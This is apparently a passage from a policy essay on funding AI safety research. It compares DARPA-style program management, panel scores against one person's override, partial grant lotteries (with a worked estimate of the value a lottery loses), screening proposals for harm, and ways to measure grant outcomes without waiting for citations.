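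Other parts of the US government are setting goals first, as a DARPA manager would. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* describes a joint program of DARPA, NSF and CAISI, the government's center for AI standards. The program first identified what it considers the most critical AI challenges for national security, and is now asking universities for information. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, wants federal agencies to agree on priorities for research into AI assurance and security, and warns that ordinary procedures could leave the government permanently behind. Programs built around national security may miss safety problems that don't interest the armed forces.

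The finding about stopping projects early applies better to AI experiments than to biology, because a team testing a monitor on existing models may know within weeks whether it works. But a mathematician working on a new theory of learning may have nothing to show for two years, so an early review would reveal little and encourage lower-risk research.

The Air Force's better results from open competitions may also apply to AI safety, but open competitions depend on good applications. Coefficient Giving says it received none for many critical gaps in the field. It has therefore put more effort into deciding what the field lacks and finding founders to build it, and has closed an open call for proposals to free up staff.

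*What's wrong with grantmaking?* objects to both open calls and headhunting. Open calls require applicants both to see what the field needs and to be able to do it, but people who are good at seeing what it needs are often busy in important jobs. Headhunting depends on overworked grantmakers and the people they know. Coefficient replies that many of its successes came from founders outside its immediate networks. It could test this by comparing the later work of founders it recruited with that of founders who applied through open calls.

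### People to run the programs

DARPA's model also needs managers, and AI safety is short of them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check the opportunities. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

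By comparison, DARPA's budget is about $30 million a year per manager, and ARPA-E's is about $19 million per director. The lower figure for Coefficient is therefore normal for this kind of job, but the higher one would leave little time for quarterly reviews and revising milestones unless the grants were few and large.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is a hiring appeal, so it naturally stresses the shortage of grantmakers. In a comment on it, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled asking why charities couldn't simply hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, suggests that few people have both the knowledge of the subject and the eye for talent that the job requires. An AI safety funder could borrow such people from universities and companies for a few years, as DARPA does, though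 it would often compete with AI companies for them.

### One person's judgment against the panel's

Wang's study of rejected ICLR papers is the evidence closest in subject to AI safety, because many of the people who review machine-learning papers could also review AI safety proposals. It supports funding the proposals with the next-highest average scores over those with a single high score. The averages were most useful when places were scarcest. With 1% more places, Wang found that the papers with the best averages ranked 10.7 percentile points above a lottery, compared with 6.6 points with 10% more places. A funder with money for two or three extra grants is closer to the 1% case.

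The study applies much less to deliberate decisions by an informed person. A program manager can call the applicant, ask what would happen if the main assumption failed, and learn things the scores don't show.

ARPA-E's directors used their judgment this way with no measurable loss in early results, though the sample was too small to rule one out. They were technical specialists choosing among proposals for one well-defined problem, but AI safety grantmakers often cover a wider range of subjects and may know many of the applicants personally. Hiding applicants' names would help less than in Austria's 1000 Ideas program, because reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote a proposal.

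*Our grantmaking process* defends making unusual bets. It was written by grantmakers who worked under the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of many small AI safety grants, and it compares their method to venture capital, in which a few successes pay for many failures. The team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical, partly to learn whether such videos could be useful. Such learning is valuable in a young field, and ARPA-E's counts of patents and papers don't include it. But the team picked out this success afterwards, so it is weak evidence for their method, just as the Internet is weak evidence for DARPA's.

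The risk that an override funds a harmful project is greater in AI safety than in most of the fields where funders have tried overrides. Such a project might reveal a way to attack AI systems or help developers build more powerful ones sooner. If ten regrantors consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of missing the danger and funding it, the chance that at least one funds it is about 40%. A funder that lets one person approve a project against the majority should therefore also let one person stop a dangerous project, or at least require a second opinion.

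### What a draw gives up

A partial lottery is useful only when a funder receives more acceptable proposals than it can afford to fund. AI safety has met this condition at some times and not at others. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, an earlier post, reported that one funding round had attracted far more promising applications than it could support. By 2026 Coefficient was complaining that it received too few good applications, while the Alignment Project had to refuse more than nine applicants in ten. A lottery could therefore make sense for the Alignment Project but would not help Coefficient.

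The value lost by using a lottery depends on how well scores predict a proposal's true value. Suppose a funder can afford a third of the acceptable proposals. It could fund the highest-scoring third or draw winners at random from the whole group. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value, where 0 means scores are uninformative and 1 means they predict true value perfectly.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top third begins 0.43 standard deviations above the average. The mean score within that third is the height of the curve at this point divided by the share selected, 0.364 / 0.333, or 1.09 standard deviations above the average. Only a fraction *r* of this advantage carries over to true value, so the best-scoring third should be better than average by 1.09 × *r* standard deviations. A draw picks proposals of average value. Its expected loss per grant is therefore:

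loss = 1.09 × *r* standard deviations of true value

At *r* = 0.1 the loss is 0.11 standard deviations, which many funders would accept for a fairer or quicker process. At *r* = 0.5 it is 0.55, which is hard to justify. The loss also grows as the share of proposals the funder can afford shrinks. If that share is only a tenth, the multiplier rises from 1.09 to 1.75.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety proposals, and estimates from elsewhere vary widely. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.56 between reviewers' scores and citations for 126 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. That is probably near the upper limit, because the papers were finished and the study could trace their citations.

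Wang's results imply a much lower figure. The rejected papers with the best averages gained 6.6 percentile points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were the top 6.5% of their pool, so their scores should have been about 1.95 standard deviations above the pool's average. Dividing the gain by this distance gives an *r* of roughly 0.13. For NIH grants, the figures in Science in the Classroom give an *r* of just under 0.08.

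The lower values are the better guide for a lottery, because reviewers have already removed the weakest proposals and scores predict less when the remaining proposals are similar. Clancy concludes from a wider set of studies in *What does peer review know?* that review scores contain real but weak information. In one of these studies, NIH grants funded only because of the 2009 stimulus law had a 4% chance of producing a paper in the top 5% by citations, compared with 7% for grants that had qualified normally.

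Language models may be lowering *r* further. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines a European fellowship program in which the share of proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold fell from about 20% to about 5% as applicants took up language models. The timing doesn't prove that the models caused the drop, but if they help every applicant write a polished proposal, reviewers will find it harder to tell good ideas from weak ones. The same problem probably applies to AI safety grants, since applicants in that field are unlikely to be late adopters of language models.

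### Rare successes and harmful projects

The formula treats value as fairly evenly spread across projects, but funders of risky research usually expect a few projects to matter far more than the rest. In that case, the standard deviation is a poor unit because a few huge successes determine its size. The share of total value that a lottery draw loses is a better measure.

The table is based on an assumed lognormal distribution of value, in which the best tenth of proposals hold about three-quarters of the total. In the last two columns, *r* is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of value. The last column gives the approximate chance that the best of 30 proposals wins one of ten grants when the funder follows the scores. In a random draw, that chance is 33% whatever the value of *r*.

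| *r* | Loss from a draw if value is evenly spread | Loss from a draw if a few proposals hold most of the value | Chance that scores select the best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 standard deviations | 18% of expected value | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 standard deviations | 41% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 standard deviations | 53% | 75% |

Even weak scores are worth using when a few projects hold most of the value, because a fifth of the expected results is a large loss to accept for fairness. However, the calculation assumes that reviewers recognize the very best ideas as well as they recognize ordinary differences, and they may not. Clancy describes a study of three medical journals, which had rejected the 14 submissions that later received the most citations. If reviewers tend to dislike the most valuable proposals, a lottery loses less than the table shows and could even do better than the scores.

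A funder can reduce the loss by funding any proposal that reviewers consider outstanding, as Austria's FWF does, and holding a lottery only among the rest. NIH panels showed some ability to recognize outstanding proposals, so this is probably the safest form of lottery for AI safety research.

Harmful projects affect the expected value of a grant lottery more than rare successes do. A funder might have ten grants to award among 30 acceptable proposals, of which 29 would each do one unit of good and one would do 20 units of harm. A draw among all 30 has an expected value of 3 units, compared with 10 if reviewers remove the harmful proposal first. Proposals therefore need a check for harm before the draw, and a simple vote on scientific quality isn't enough. That check can be slow. In the discussion of longer grants, one commenter says some decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund take so long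 partly because of the danger of spreading harmful information, which nobody on the team may have the expertise to assess.

Another objection, from *Lotteries for everything*, is that a scientist who makes an interesting discovery with one lottery grant might wait years to win the next. With a one-in-three chance each time, only one researcher in 27 would win three draws in a row. The author suggests using lotteries only for pilot projects and people early in their careers. Much early-stage AI safety work fits that description, so lotteries could suit it if successful projects can get further money in some other way.

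A grantmaker at Coefficient argues in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the job isn't mainly about choosing between borderline proposals. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* lists other tasks, such as finding founders, designing programs and advising researchers on strategy. If these matter more, a lottery addresses a minor problem. A draw among borderline proposals could still leave more time for the other tasks, but it would save little time because somebody would still have to read the proposals and check them for danger.

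### Measuring results without waiting for citations

The studies of HHMI, NIH and 1000 Ideas relied heavily on citations. This method works badly for AI safety research, because the AI models in a paper may be obsolete before other papers cite it. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tried to identify influential ICLR papers from the network of citations between them. Its two measures that depended on later citations within the conference covered only 35% and 18% of the papers. They also failed on most of the papers that won the conference's best-paper awards in 2024 and 2025.

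Early counts can also mislead because databases are slow to index new work. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, an apparent tie in earlier figures disappeared once the database included more recent papers. Some AI safety research appears only as software, blog posts or advice to a developer, and may never enter such a database. A safety paper can even gain citations because other researchers use its method to make AI more capable rather than safer.

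Funders could instead have experts rate the results without knowing which projects won grants, or check whether developers adopted a method and whether other teams could reproduce it. They could also record whether applicants were still working on AI safety two years later. These measures are available sooner than citations, and funders can collect them for both rejected and funded applicants.

Funders need records of refused proposals to learn what their reviewers missed. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of borderline ICLR papers, had to leave out conferences that don't publish their rejections for this reason. An AI safety funder doesn't need to publish refused proposals, but it could keep their scores, ask applicants for permission to contact them later, and share anonymous data with researchers.

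Such records from the Alignment Project's first round would cover 60 winners and about 740 refused applicants. If half of the refused applicants were still working on AI safety after two years, comparing the two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points or more. Pooling three rounds of the same size would lower that threshold to about 11 points. By the same standards, the trial of hits calculated earlier would need about 860 grants in total, or more than 14 such rounds.

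Reviewers presumably chose stronger applicants, and a larger sample doesn't remove that selection effect, but a small lottery would. If a funder drew 20 winners from 40 borderline applicants in each of five rounds, it could compare 100 winners with 100 very similar losers and detect a difference of about 20 points. Several funders running the same kind of draw could reach that number in a year or two. AI safety has so little evidence about its own grants that this information may be a better reason to hold a draw than fairness or saved time. Confining the draw to borderline proposals also limits how much a funder could lose by choosing at random.

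Simulation might eventually let funders test selection methods without making real awards. *Silicon Reviewers* proposes training AI agents on past reviews until they behave like a real panel, then using them to compare golden tickets, lotteries and different mixes of reviewers. It notes that a quarter of real funding decisions would change with different reviewers, and that experiments with real grants are expensive. But the method needs complete records connecting past reviews to later results, which AI safety funders would have to collect first.
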